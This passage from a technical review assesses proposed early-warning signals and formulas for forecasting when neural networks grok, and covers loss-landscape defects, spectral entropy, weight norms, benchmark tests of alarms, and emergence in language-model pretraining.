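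On two other operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, the network never generalised, yet the defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value. It rose at least 513-fold in the successful runs, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups. But Xu notes that the two groups' early curves overlap, and a higher threshold would therefore give a later warning. The failed runs are also an imperfect test for false alarms, because some of these networks may have learned part of the rule. Xu reports only that their held-out accuracy never exceeded 78%.

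*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends the test to two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and gives the number of brackets still open at each position. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalised. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of them and never came in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalised, and the table of individual runs lists an alarm before generalisation in all 15.

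The lead time depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. Xu uses two thresholds, and the table compares them for the same seeds and learning rates. The stricter one requires 98% accuracy at three checks in a row.

| Task and seed | Alarm (step) | Lead before 95% accuracy | Lead before sustained 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 800 | 7,300 |
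| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

On Dyck, most of the lead before 98% therefore comes after the network has already reached 95%.

### A power law that can't forecast

Xu reports that the lead time grows faster than the generalisation time T. For SCAN, the fitted law is

lead ≈ 0.149 · T^1.18

The exponent is 1.13 for Dyck and 1.27 for modular arithmetic. In the slowest runs, the warning came within the first 5% of training, and Xu concludes that it is most useful when training is slow.

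A simpler explanation for the exponent is that the alarm comes early however long generalisation takes. On SCAN, it came between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalisation times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000 steps. The lead is the generalisation time minus the alarm time, so it makes up a larger share of slower runs. That alone gives an exponent above 1. The law can't hold for very slow runs, because for T = 115,000 it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

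The time of the alarm gives little information about T, which someone would need to work out from it to forecast generalisation. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both raised an alarm at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The three Dyck runs in the table all raised an alarm at step 200 and reached sustained 98% accuracy at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

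The fit for modular arithmetic also includes only 43 of Xu's 72 runs, those with a detectable alarm. The 72 runs covered the four learnable operations at six learning rates, with three seeds for each combination. At the highest learning rates, memorisation and generalisation overlap, and the alarm gives little or no warning.

Xu reports no false positives on SCAN and Dyck, but this means only that the six control runs without weight decay never generalised. A false-alarm rate would require counting how many of those runs raised an alarm. Measuring the defect with five pairs of batches also takes 20 gradient calculations, which adds about 20% to the computation needed for training if repeated every 100 steps.

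### Does raising the defect bring generalisation forward?

Xu tested for a causal role by first recording the 16 directions in which the attention weights moved most during an ordinary run on modular arithmetic. In new runs, Xu kept the part of the gradient along these directions and multiplied the rest by 1 − s from step 500. At s = 0.75, networks generalised 600 to 800 steps later than usual. At s = 1, which removes everything outside the 16 directions, none of 12 runs generalised. Xu concludes that movement outside these directions is necessary for generalisation.

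The result at s = 1 is weak evidence for this, because random directions also blocked generalisation. A network that can move in only 16 of about 290,000 directions can hardly learn anything. At lower values of s, random directions made less than 50 steps of difference, but that doesn't show that the recorded directions are special. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so multiplying the rest by 1 − s shrinks the whole gradient almost evenly, and AdamW cancels most of that change.

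Xu raised the defect on modular arithmetic by repeatedly pushing the weights in the direction θ_AB − θ_BA, but all 27 runs generalised at about the usual time. A high defect is therefore not enough to make generalisation happen earlier.

The results differed on the other tasks. A single strong push roughly halved the generalisation time on Dyck, from 2,900 steps to 1,500, but on SCAN it prevented generalisation within the training budget. Repeated noise, a milder way to raise the defect, shortened training on both. Xu reports a 32% gain on SCAN relative to the fastest ordinary run, but that run took about 9,500 steps and the run with noise took 8,500, a reduction of 11%.

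Xu also claims that movement outside the recorded directions is necessary for generalisation on all three tasks. On Dyck, however, both ways of suppressing this movement only delayed generalisation. On SCAN, removing it from the gradient also only delayed generalisation, although penalising it prevented generalisation within the budget. The movement evidently helps, but these experiments don't show that it is necessary.

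Xu's two preprints also report different results for another possible signal, the singular values of the attention weights. One singular value came to dominate the others shortly before generalisation in modular arithmetic, but only after generalisation on SCAN and Dyck, so this isn't a general precursor.

### How many directions the representations use

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a preprint, look at the network's representations instead of its gradients. They pass 512 training examples through the network and record the 128 numbers that each produces just before the final scores. They then measure how much these lists of numbers vary in each direction. If p_k is the share of the variance in direction k and d is the number of directions, the spectral entropy is

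H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d

It is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if all the variance is in one direction. With 128 directions, a value of 0.61 corresponds to variance spread evenly over about 19 of them.

Ten one-layer transformers, each trained from a different seed on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 97, memorised their training data within about 500 steps and reached 99% held-out accuracy after 14,360 steps on average. Over that time the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.609. In five separate runs, the entropy fell as the representations aligned with the waves of the rotation circuit (mean correlation −0.82), so it seems to track the formation of the general solution.

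The average entropy at the moment of generalisation is 0.609, so some runs must generalise above that value. In the five additional runs, three networks had an entropy of 0.617 or more when they generalised. This contradicts Truong and colleagues' description of 0.609 as a critical threshold that every run crosses before generalising. The reported average lead of 1,020 steps is for a different alarm, which goes off when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within a short window. That alarm went off before generalisation in all ten runs on addition, but in only five of ten on combining permutations.

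They also fitted a formula for the remaining time:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of H = 0.70, the fit predicts about 4,700 remaining steps. It explains 54% of the variance in the remaining time (R² = 0.543), and the 95% prediction interval is about ±6,000 steps, which is wide for runs that take about 14,000 steps. The comparison of entropy with six other predictors, including the weight norm, omits the number of steps already completed, which is the obvious baseline because the remaining time falls by one step with every step completed.

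The reported average forecast error of 4.1% refers to forecasts made just before generalisation. By then, forecasting that the network will generalise at the next check, 200 steps later, would do at least as well. The reported warning of 12,370 steps is also less useful than it sounds, because it is counted from the first forecast within 20% of the right answer, and nobody watching a run would know which forecast that was. At the initial entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the average for the task. A typical run therefore gets a good forecast at the start, before its entropy provides any information about that particular run.

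Truong and colleagues tested whether falling entropy causes generalisation by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each example's representation during training. This delayed generalisation by 5,020 steps on average (p = 0.044). When they also forced the weight norm to follow its usual course, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 runs generalised. The norm therefore can't explain the delay. But the mixing also makes the task harder, regardless of its effect on entropy, because the other example usually has a different answer. The researchers acknowledge that such side effects could be responsible for the delay.

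The entropy threshold also gave a clear false alarm. A feed-forward network trained on modulus 41 memorised its data and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its held-out accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Evidently, representations can concentrate in a few directions that are useless for the general rule.

### Heavy tails and a later loss of generalisation

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, use a signal that depends only on the weights. For each weight matrix W with N rows, they calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how strongly the layer responds in different directions. In a random matrix these stay within a limited range. Training produces a tail of much larger ones, whose frequency falls roughly as

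density ∝ x^(−α)

where x is the size of the eigenvalue. With α = 4, doubling the size makes an eigenvalue 16 times rarer, and with α = 2 only four times rarer. A lower α therefore means a heavier tail. According to the theory they use, values above about 5 indicate a layer that is still close to random, 2 is ideal, and values below 2 suggest overfitting.

They trained a small feed-forward network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay and with initial weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The training data never changed, whereas Varma and colleagues made networks lose the general solution by removing training data.

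| Stage | α, first hidden layer | α, second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before generalisation (100,000 steps) | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Peak test accuracy (1 million steps) | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| After the loss (10 million steps) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The exponent's large drop coincides with the rise in test accuracy, so it gives little early warning of generalisation. It may help detect the later loss of generalisation, because the network has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy at both 100,000 and ten million steps, but the exponents are very different. Prakash and Martin also tracked the weight norm, the share of inactive neurons, an entropy of the weights, and a complexity measure based on how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. None of these clearly distinguished the loss of generalisation from the earlier stages. The norm, for example, kept rising.

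Prakash and Martin present the exponent as an advance warning, but they don't give a lead time or a false-alarm rate. They also acknowledge that an exponent near or below 2 in a layer may not have a simple relation to performance. A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), reports the same pattern, again in feed-forward networks.

A second proposed warning sign is the presence of correlation traps, which are found by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix at random and looking for eigenvalues larger than random-matrix theory allows. After the loss of generalisation, the first hidden layer had 7.5 traps on average. But traps can also occur without a loss of generalisation. A comparison run with a weight decay of 0.01 ended with two traps in the first hidden layer and one in the next, although its test accuracy stayed close to its peak.

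Complexity measures can also be used to intervene in training. According to Truong and colleagues, DeMoss and colleagues (2024) calculated a spectral entropy from the weight matrices and added it to the loss as a penalty, which brought about late generalisation. This shows that simpler weights can help, but not how early a fall in complexity would signal generalisation.

### Can the weight norm serve as an alarm?

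Results for the weight norm seem to conflict because the methods use different thresholds. Golwala's alarm waits for the norm to fall by a fixed 25%, and it came too late on multiplication. The first-passage formula of Truong and colleagues predicts when a network will generalise from the norm at which similar networks have generalised before.

Suppose the weight norm is now 70, similar networks generalise at 55, and the squared norm shrinks by 0.048% per step. The norm will reach 55 in about 1,000 steps. An alarm set for a 25% drop goes off when the norm reaches 52.5, which takes about 1,200 steps. The alarm therefore comes about 200 steps after generalisation, even though the norm predicts generalisation perfectly in this example.

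Golwala's figures support this explanation. The norm alarm's timing varied no more between seeds than the ILDR alarm's, so setting it to trigger at a smaller percentage drop would probably have given a warning of similar quality. But in the run on permutations, the same 25% drop came long before generalisation, so no single percentage suits every task.

Calibration helps only if the norm falls towards a consistent value. In the spectral entropy experiments, the norm rose during memorisation and then levelled off, and it explained only 7% of the variance in the remaining time. Those runs used the same task as the first-passage example, but with 20% of the pairs instead of 40%. The norm also kept rising in Prakash and Martin's digit network, and with LayerNorm the total norm at generalisation varies between settings. Even where the norm falls steadily, setting the threshold requires finished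 runs on the same task, so the norm can't provide a calibrated alarm on the first run of a new task.

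## Can the step at which a network generalises be forecast?

A forecast of generalisation needs a predicted time, a range of error, and evidence that the method rarely gives false alarms. An alarm that usually comes before generalisation isn't enough if the length of the wait is unknown. Two lines of work from 2026, both still preprints, attempt such forecasts. Truong and colleagues calculate the length of the delay from a formula. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Howe, fits alarms to several hundred finished runs and proposes rules for judging them.

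### What counts as a forecast

Howe defines the event to be forecast as the first time a run crosses a fixed level of performance. An earlier definition set the level at half of the run's own maximum, but it failed twice because a single outlier late in training can change that level. The forecaster uses only the measurements made so far and may raise one alarm. An alarm after the event scores a lead time of zero, and a run that generalises without an alarm counts as a miss.

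Lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, because a rule that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead. Howe therefore chooses thresholds using only the training runs, and considers only rules that raise false alarms in at most 5% of the negative runs. A negative run that merely stopped too soon is a weak test, because an alarm in it may have been correct. Better tests are runs in which the network has settled on the wrong structure, or in which the experimenter has made the ability impossible to learn, for example by removing from the data what the network needs to learn it.

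Howe requires at least five negative runs in each part of the data, after a fit based on a single one proved useless. Five is still very few, because a rule that raises no false alarms in five runs, as a 5% cap on the false-alarm rate requires, could still have a true rate as high as 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 negative runs with no false alarms.

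The error range should also come from finished runs. An experimenter can forecast the generalisation step for a set of these runs, find the error that 90% of the forecasts stay within, and attach that margin to new forecasts. The experimenter can then check on further runs whether about 90% of the networks generalise within the forecast range. The strictest test is a blind one, in which the experimenter fixes and publishes every constant before training new networks, then scores the forecasts once.

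### A formula with two measured constants

To adapt the delay formula to AdamW, Truong and colleagues multiply the rate of shrinking by a measured factor κ:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

With κ = 0.24, the value for a one-layer transformer, the earlier example (η = 0.001, λ = 1 and V_mem/V* = 4) gives 1.386 / 0.00048, or about 2,890 steps.

Part of the correction arises because they fit a constant rate of shrinking, but under AdamW the squared norm levels off above zero, so the shrinking slows down. When they allowed for this in a two-layer transformer, the factor rose from 0.37 to 0.67, and its spread across seeds fell from 15% to 6% of the mean. The constant rate is therefore an average over the whole plateau, and extrapolating the faster rate measured early in a new run would predict generalisation too soon.

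To test the formula, Truong and colleagues set both constants using ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97. This gave κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501, the median squared norm at which held-out accuracy first reached 50%. In the one-layer transformer, V is about 11,800 at memorisation, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,080 steps, compared with a measured delay of roughly 2,800. They then applied the same constants to 46 other runs, using each run's own V_mem.

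| Test runs | Number | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, modulus 97, other η or λ | 26 | 17.7% |
| Network without attention, modulus 97, other λ | 8 | 19.2% |
| One-layer transformer, modulus 89 | 3 | 9.5% |
| One-layer transformer, modulus 113 | 3 | 28.0% |
| One-layer transformer, modulus 67 | 3 | 45.9% |
| One-layer transformer, modulus 53 | 3 | 69.5% |
| All | 46 | 23.3% |

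The delays in the top row differ by a factor of 41, so an error of 17.7% is a good result, but much of that accuracy comes from dividing by ηλ. Ordinary runs at the calibration setting generalised after about 3,000 steps. Scaling that figure in inverse proportion to ηλ, without measuring any norm, predicts the median generalisation times of the nine settings in the top row with an average error of about 23%. The comparison slightly favours this simpler rule, because taking medians removes some of the variation between seeds. Truong and colleagues compare their formula only with a version that uses the norm after generalisation, which had larger errors even though it used information not available in advance.

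The formula does badly on new moduli, where its mean error over 12 runs was 38%, compared with 23.3% overall. The runs without attention are also a weaker test than they appear, because four of the ten calibration runs used the same network.

Truong and colleagues attribute the errors at small moduli to V*, which was only 1,203 at modulus 53. But even with that value, the formula gives a delay of about 3,600 steps for networks that took about 8,100 to generalise. They suggest setting V* to a fixed share of V_mem, because V*/V_mem stays near 0.195 in one-layer transformers. That wouldn't help either, because a fixed ratio makes the logarithm constant. The formula would then give about 3,240 steps for every modulus at these settings, whereas the median generalisation times ranged from 2,600 to 8,100.

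An earlier rule by Truong and colleagues, also meant to be applied at memorisation, had a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. The newer formula looks considerably better, though the two errors were measured on different sets of runs.

### Which inputs are available in time?

An experimenter knows η and λ before training and can measure V_mem at memorisation. κ and V* must come from earlier runs that generalised, because κ is measured over the whole plateau and V* is measured in a network that has reached 50% held-out accuracy.

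The earlier runs also have to use a very similar network. Truong and colleagues tested two versions of a two-layer transformer that differed in normalisation and other details. At memorisation, V was about 12,540 in the version without LayerNorm and 2,573 in the version with it. With the constants from the table above, the formula would give a delay of under 60 steps for the LayerNorm version. The real delays must have exceeded 200 steps, because the fits to these runs leave out 100 steps at each end of the plateau.

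The formula gives a time for any network that memorises with weight decay and a norm above the threshold, even if that network will never generalise. All 46 test runs generalised, so the test can't measure how often such false forecasts occur. Of what Howe's standards require, Truong and colleagues provide a stated time and an average error on separate runs, but not an error range with checked coverage, a false-alarm rate or a blind test.

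### The weights also have to turn

The weight vector also has to change direction, and Truong and colleagues derive a minimum angle α* between the weights at memorisation and those at generalisation. Leaving out two error terms, it is given by

sin α* = M / (2G√V_mem)

M is the amount by which the scores must change to correct enough of the held-out answers. G is the largest effect that a small change in the weights can have on a score, per unit of change. If the weights have turned by an angle α and their norm has not grown, their component at right angles to their old direction is at most √V_mem · sin α. This component can both raise the correct score and lower the competing one, so its combined effect is at most 2G√V_mem · sin α. Correcting the answers requires this bound to be at least M.

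Using measured values of M (about 800), G (about 11) and √V_mem (about 109), Truong and colleagues calculate sin α* = 0.73 and an angle of 47°, almost exactly the angle seen in training. This is an arithmetic error, because 800 divided by 22 × 109 is 0.33, which corresponds to an angle of about 20°. With this correction, the theorem would still set a lower limit, but it doesn't predict the observed angle. The lower limit is also uncertain because it omits error terms. The preprint treats these as small in practice, but its worst-case bound for one of them is 1,450, which is larger than M.

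A purely empirical pattern holds up better. Across five moduli, the observed sin α* multiplied by √V_mem stayed within a few per cent of 83. Using the value from modulus 89, the paper predicted an angle of 47.2° for modulus 97, and the measured angle was 47.8°. This forecasts the angle but not the time, and the paper has no formula for how fast the weights turn. It also reports that all 36 runs in a wider test passed the critical angle before generalising, but this was almost bound to happen because it read the critical angle at 50% held-out accuracy and counted generalisation from 99%.

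The direction of the weights may matter more for timing than their norm. In six runs, the norm approached its final value about four times faster than the direction did. If the direction is the slower of the two, the formula works because norm and direction normally change together, not because the fall in norm determines when the network generalises.

Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorisation, which lowers V by 19% without changing the direction of the weight vector. By the formula, the network should then have generalised about 420 steps sooner. Instead, the median change over three seeds was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. The expected change lies just outside that interval. Three seeds are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the idea that the norm alone doesn't determine when the network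 generalises.

The freeze experiments show that a forecast can be badly wrong when norm and direction stop changing together. The three runs with a frozen norm had the same formula inputs as an ordinary run, so the formula would have forecast a delay of about 3,080 steps. None of them had generalised after 30,000 steps, so the forecast was already almost ten times too short, even if they would have generalised with more training. The three runs without weight decay are consistent with the formula, which gives an infinite delay when λ is zero.

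### How much do seeds differ?

Runs with identical settings generalise at different times, but a rule that uses only the settings gives them all the same forecast. At the calibration setting, the standard deviation of the generalisation time was about 20% of the mean, or 600 steps for a mean of 3,000. If the times are normally distributed, 95% of runs would generalise between about 1,800 and 4,200 steps, and a forecast equal to the true mean would be wrong by 16% on average.

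Truong and colleagues treat the 20% as a floor and say their error of 17.7% could fall below it because the noise partly averages out over 26 runs. But absolute errors don't cancel when averaged. The more likely reason is that the 20% is a standard deviation and the 17.7% is a mean absolute error, which is normally smaller. A standard deviation of 20% corresponds to a mean absolute error of 16%, and 17.7% is above that.

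A better forecast requires information about the individual run. The formula includes one such measurement, V_mem, but it enters through a logarithm, so in the main setting a V_mem 5% above average lengthens the forecast by only about 3%. The rate of shrinking, κ, matters more, because a 15% higher κ shortens the delay by 13%. Over 13 seeds at the main setting, the standard deviation of κ was 32% of the mean, but nobody can measure a run's κ over the full plateau until the plateau ends.

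Truong and colleagues tested the formula on the two-layer transformer without LayerNorm. They set the constants with 20 seeds and forecast the time to 95% accuracy for nine others, with a mean error of 15.5%. But the times to 95% had a standard deviation of only 18% of their mean, so forecasting the average for every run would have given an error of about 14%. The formula was therefore no use for predicting how seeds would differ. When they used each run's own κ, the error fell to 5.1%. That isn't a forecast, but it suggests that most of the error came from differences in the rate of shrinking. The preprint's list of highlights presents this test as a transfer from the one-layer transformer, but its detailed account shows that both constants came from the two-layer one.

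The accuracy threshold adds a further difficulty. All 29 networks reached 95% between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Twenty of them reached 99% soon afterwards, at step 3,430 on average, but the other nine took until step 27,840 on average. In those nine, the weight norm fell too far after the network had reached 95% and then slowly grew back, while accuracy stayed just below 99%. If r is the lowest later value of V divided by its value at 95% accuracy, the extra wait is roughly

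extra wait ≈ 0.025 · r^(−5.51) × (delay to 95% accuracy)

The extra wait is about 9% of the original delay when V falls by 20%, and almost four times the original delay when V falls by 60%. Truong and colleagues fitted this relation to the same 29 runs and didn't test it on others. The relation also can't be used until the norm has stopped falling, which is after the network has learned most of the task.

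Repeating a run with the same seed, code and hardware gives almost the same result, so in principle something about the initial weights or the training pairs explains why networks with different seeds generalise at different steps. Current forecasting methods don't measure it early enough.

### Alarms tested on 466 runs

Truong and colleagues calculate the generalisation time from a few quantities, whereas Howe looks for alarms in the whole record of a run. The benchmark consists of 466 existing runs. Some train transformers on modular arithmetic, and others train feed-forward networks on handwritten digits, set up to generalise late as in *Omnigrok*. Many include the interventions from Howe's earlier preprints, the norm clamp and the extra loss term that groups related examples. These interventions change the generalisation time by a factor of up to about 100 and break the usual link between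 the weight norm and generalisation, so the benchmark can reveal which forecasters depend on that link.

A forecaster that combined several measurements gave the best result. On held-out seeds of the digit task, its median lead was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, and it raised no alarms in runs where the network had learned the wrong structure. Howe then recorded four predictions before training new networks, some with the norm clamped at a value absent from the forecaster's earlier data. All four predictions came true, and the median lead was 18,000 steps, far above the preset minimum of 5,200.

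This is better evidence than exists for most proposed precursors, because it includes negative runs and a test on new runs. The forecast is still limited. The alarm indicates that generalisation is likely, and the typical lead gives a rough idea of when, but Howe reports no error range for these runs, so it is unclear how much the lead varies. Howe gives the number of negative runs behind each result only in the preprint's code repository. The predictions were also recorded there, and no outside registry holds a copy.

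### Few false alarms or robustness to change

The same forecasters did much worse when Howe fitted them only to ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. An alarm based on the weight norm alone had a median lead of zero. The performance of the combined forecaster, the best on ordinary runs, also dropped sharply.

The rule failed because of the measurements that had kept its false alarms low. In ordinary runs, a network generalises only after its norm has reached a certain range, so a rule that checks the norm can ignore networks that show some of the right structure but are not about to generalise. The interventions hold the norm at levels where ordinary networks never generalise. Some of the networks trained this way generalise anyway, and the rule misses them. For instance, an alarm that waits for a low norm would have missed the run in Howe's earlier preprint that generalised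 early with more than twice the usual norm.

A simpler alarm, which used only a probe of what the network had learned and ignored the norm, kept working on the changed runs, with a median lead of between 4,400 and 16,400 steps. But it easily raises false alarms in networks that learn part of the right structure and then stall. Howe concludes that there is a trade-off: the information that suppresses false alarms under familiar training is also the most likely to mislead when the training changes.

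Howe partly fixed this by using knowledge of the mechanism, combining the probe with a range of norms at which a network can generalise. The limits of that range came from the earlier clamp experiments instead of being fitted to the ordinary runs. On the changed runs, this alarm had a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay, and missed no run that generalised. But the range has to be worked out beforehand, and nobody has done this for most tasks.

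Thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic also failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa. A measurement can be informative on both tasks but need a different threshold for each.

No forecaster met the 5% cap on one set of runs from the algorithmic tasks. The negative runs in this set had formed the relevant structure but were blocked from generalising, and they showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump. Any threshold high enough to exclude them would also exclude the successful runs until it was too late to give a warning. Howe's earlier measurements on modular addition showed the same problem on a smaller scale.

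The most impressive lead time in the study, 34,200 steps on validation runs, came from a spectral probe that needed no correct answers. But in a confirmation test that Howe had specified beforehand, the probe raised false alarms on new negative runs. Examining individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting the intervention. If most runs with an extra loss term generalise and most runs without it don't, a probe that responds to the term will seem to forecast generalisation, even if it can't tell which of the runs with the term will succeed. Comparing successful and failed runs within each type of training would reveal this.

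### When a speed-up invalidates the forecast

These failures matter to anyone who wants to both shorten the delay and forecast when it will end. Forecasts rely on a relation between a measured quantity and the time left before the network generalises. A change that makes the network generalise sooner may alter that relation, making a previously accurate forecasting method unreliable.

The formula already accounts for some changes, such as a different learning rate. Doubling the rate from 0.001 to 0.002 should halve the delay, and in the runs of Truong and colleagues the generalisation time fell from about 3,000 steps to 1,700.

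Other methods remove the process that the formula describes. ⊥Grad, developed by Prieto and colleagues, removes the part of the gradient along the weights and works without weight decay. With λ = 0 the formula gives an infinite delay, but their network reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps. A norm clamp causes a similar problem. If the norm stays above the threshold, V never reaches V* and the formula gives no time, yet the clamped networks of Truong and colleagues generalised at every norm in their main experiment. Their delays follow an exponential law, but its exponent differs between types of network, so it must be calibrated for each type.

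A successful speed-up also leaves less time for a warning. If training and held-out accuracy rise together within a few hundred steps, there is no plateau left, and an alarm like Golwala's, which needs a baseline at step 3,000, can't go off in time.

Acting on a forecast makes it harder to check. If an experimenter raises the weight decay whenever an alarm goes off, nobody can tell when those networks would have generalised otherwise. Leaving the weight decay unchanged in a random half of them would allow a fair test of the forecast and show how much the intervention helps.

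Recalibration takes less compute after a speed-up because each run is shorter, but it still needs finished runs under the new procedure, including some that fail. Howe's results suggest these runs are worth collecting. The combined forecaster that still worked at a new clamp value had apparently been fitted to runs with interventions, while the version fitted only to ordinary runs performed very poorly.

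## Do these findings help to foresee new abilities in language models?

Most of the forecasts so far concern small networks on tasks that researchers chose because they produce a delay. Language models, by contrast, spend pretraining, their first and longest training stage, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They see most passages only once, so they rarely memorise a fixed training set and then keep training on it. Delayed generalisation may therefore be rare in language models, but the methods for forecasting it could still work for abilities that appear suddenly.

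### Does the delay occur in realistic training?

In their 2025 position paper, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that delayed generalisation is not a practical concern in training the most capable models. They found it reported only on small algorithmic datasets, or on other data when experimenters had greatly enlarged the initial weights. Attempts to observe the standard effect in realistic settings had failed. Song and Ye's results support this view, since consistent delays disappeared as their task grew.

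Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that the delay does occur. They studied OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, at ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model) spread evenly over pretraining. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Different passages reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later. The passages memorised last had the longest delays. They call this local grokking because the whole model never switches from memorising to generalising at once.

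Part of this pattern follows from how Li and colleagues grouped their data. They grouped training passages by the checkpoint at which the loss settled, and test questions by the checkpoint from which the answers stayed correct, then paired groups with similar content. Every pair therefore shows a loss that levels off and an accuracy that jumps, and only the time between the two is informative. It is also doubtful that the model had memorised these passages. As they acknowledge, the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, which earlier studies might have counted as generalisation.

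They also propose two signals for monitoring generalisation. Each layer of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One signal measures how much the sequence of experts, or route, differs between passages, and the other measures how consistent a passage's experts are from layer to layer. After the loss had settled, the routes of different passages became more similar, and each route became more consistent across layers. Both signals correlated strongly with test accuracy, with coefficients between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value. Training and validation losses correlated with it much less reliably.

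These correlations don't show that the signals can forecast anything. Li and colleagues calculated them using only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. The rank correlations they report are also consistent with only four to six checkpoints. With so few points, almost any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with rising accuracy.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern. Their preprint, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, avoids fine-tuning. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability,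 so guessing would score 50%. They counted a pair as exposed if its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

For five grammatical patterns, accuracy reached 80% on the exposed pairs before it did on the others. In the 60-million-parameter model, trained with three seeds, the lag was 100 to 900 steps. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag. These results don't show that such lags are common, because only six of the benchmark's 67 sets of sentence pairs passed the filters for a measurable transition. The sixth showed no lag, and Muckatira and colleagues dropped it from the main analysis.

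It is also unclear whether exposure causes the lag. Phrases that appear word for word in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may handle sooner. Random splits don't control for this. A pair also counts as exposed if its phrase appears at any point in the 2,000 steps, even after the model has begun to answer correctly. Either way, a short lag between familiar and unfamiliar phrases is a much weaker effect than perfect training accuracy with held-out accuracy near chance.

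Sudden jumps also occur in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on puzzles in an invented programming language. Before training, the model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. They first gave partial credit as a warm-up, then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

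They call this grokking, but the model was failing its training puzzles too, so it had nothing to generalise from. The plateau is more like the one Barak and colleagues saw on sparse parity. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proposes that such plateaus occur because, until a model can reliably produce correct reasoning, most of its rewards on long problems come from lucky guesses, which teach it little.

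*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes an effect closer to the original grokking. Accuracy on the single training problem levelled off before step 100, while accuracy on other problems kept improving. This did not happen with a training set of about 1,200 problems.

### Induction heads and their precursor

The appearance of induction heads is a better-documented sudden change in pretraining. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Okafor" occurred earlier in a text and "Mrs" occurs again, the head raises the score of "Okafor" as the next word.

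This takes two steps, and normally at least two layers. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Mrs". When "Mrs" occurs again, the induction head attends to a token marked this way, "Okafor", and copies it. Since the induction head relies on this record, the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) investigates what determines when induction heads form. According to its review, Olsson and colleagues (2022) held these heads mainly responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Later work attributes learning from examples in the prompt to other heads.

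Aoyama and colleagues trained small language models with different batch sizes and context sizes, and added public models with up to 7 billion parameters. If B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the length of a sequence in tokens, their fitted equation is

updates until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but the model needs about 55% more tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

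The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed times makes the equation look more accurate than it is. Aoyama and colleagues calculated it with time measured in tokens, which is the number of updates multiplied by the number of tokens per update. Tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Because this known quantity is a factor in both the predicted and observed times, they would correlate even if the equation predicted the number of updates poorly.

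The equation also applies only if the heads form, which they never did with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In 60 further runs with controlled amounts of repetition, the heads formed only if tokens recurred often enough and tended to have the same successor each time. The second condition mattered more than twice as much as the first.

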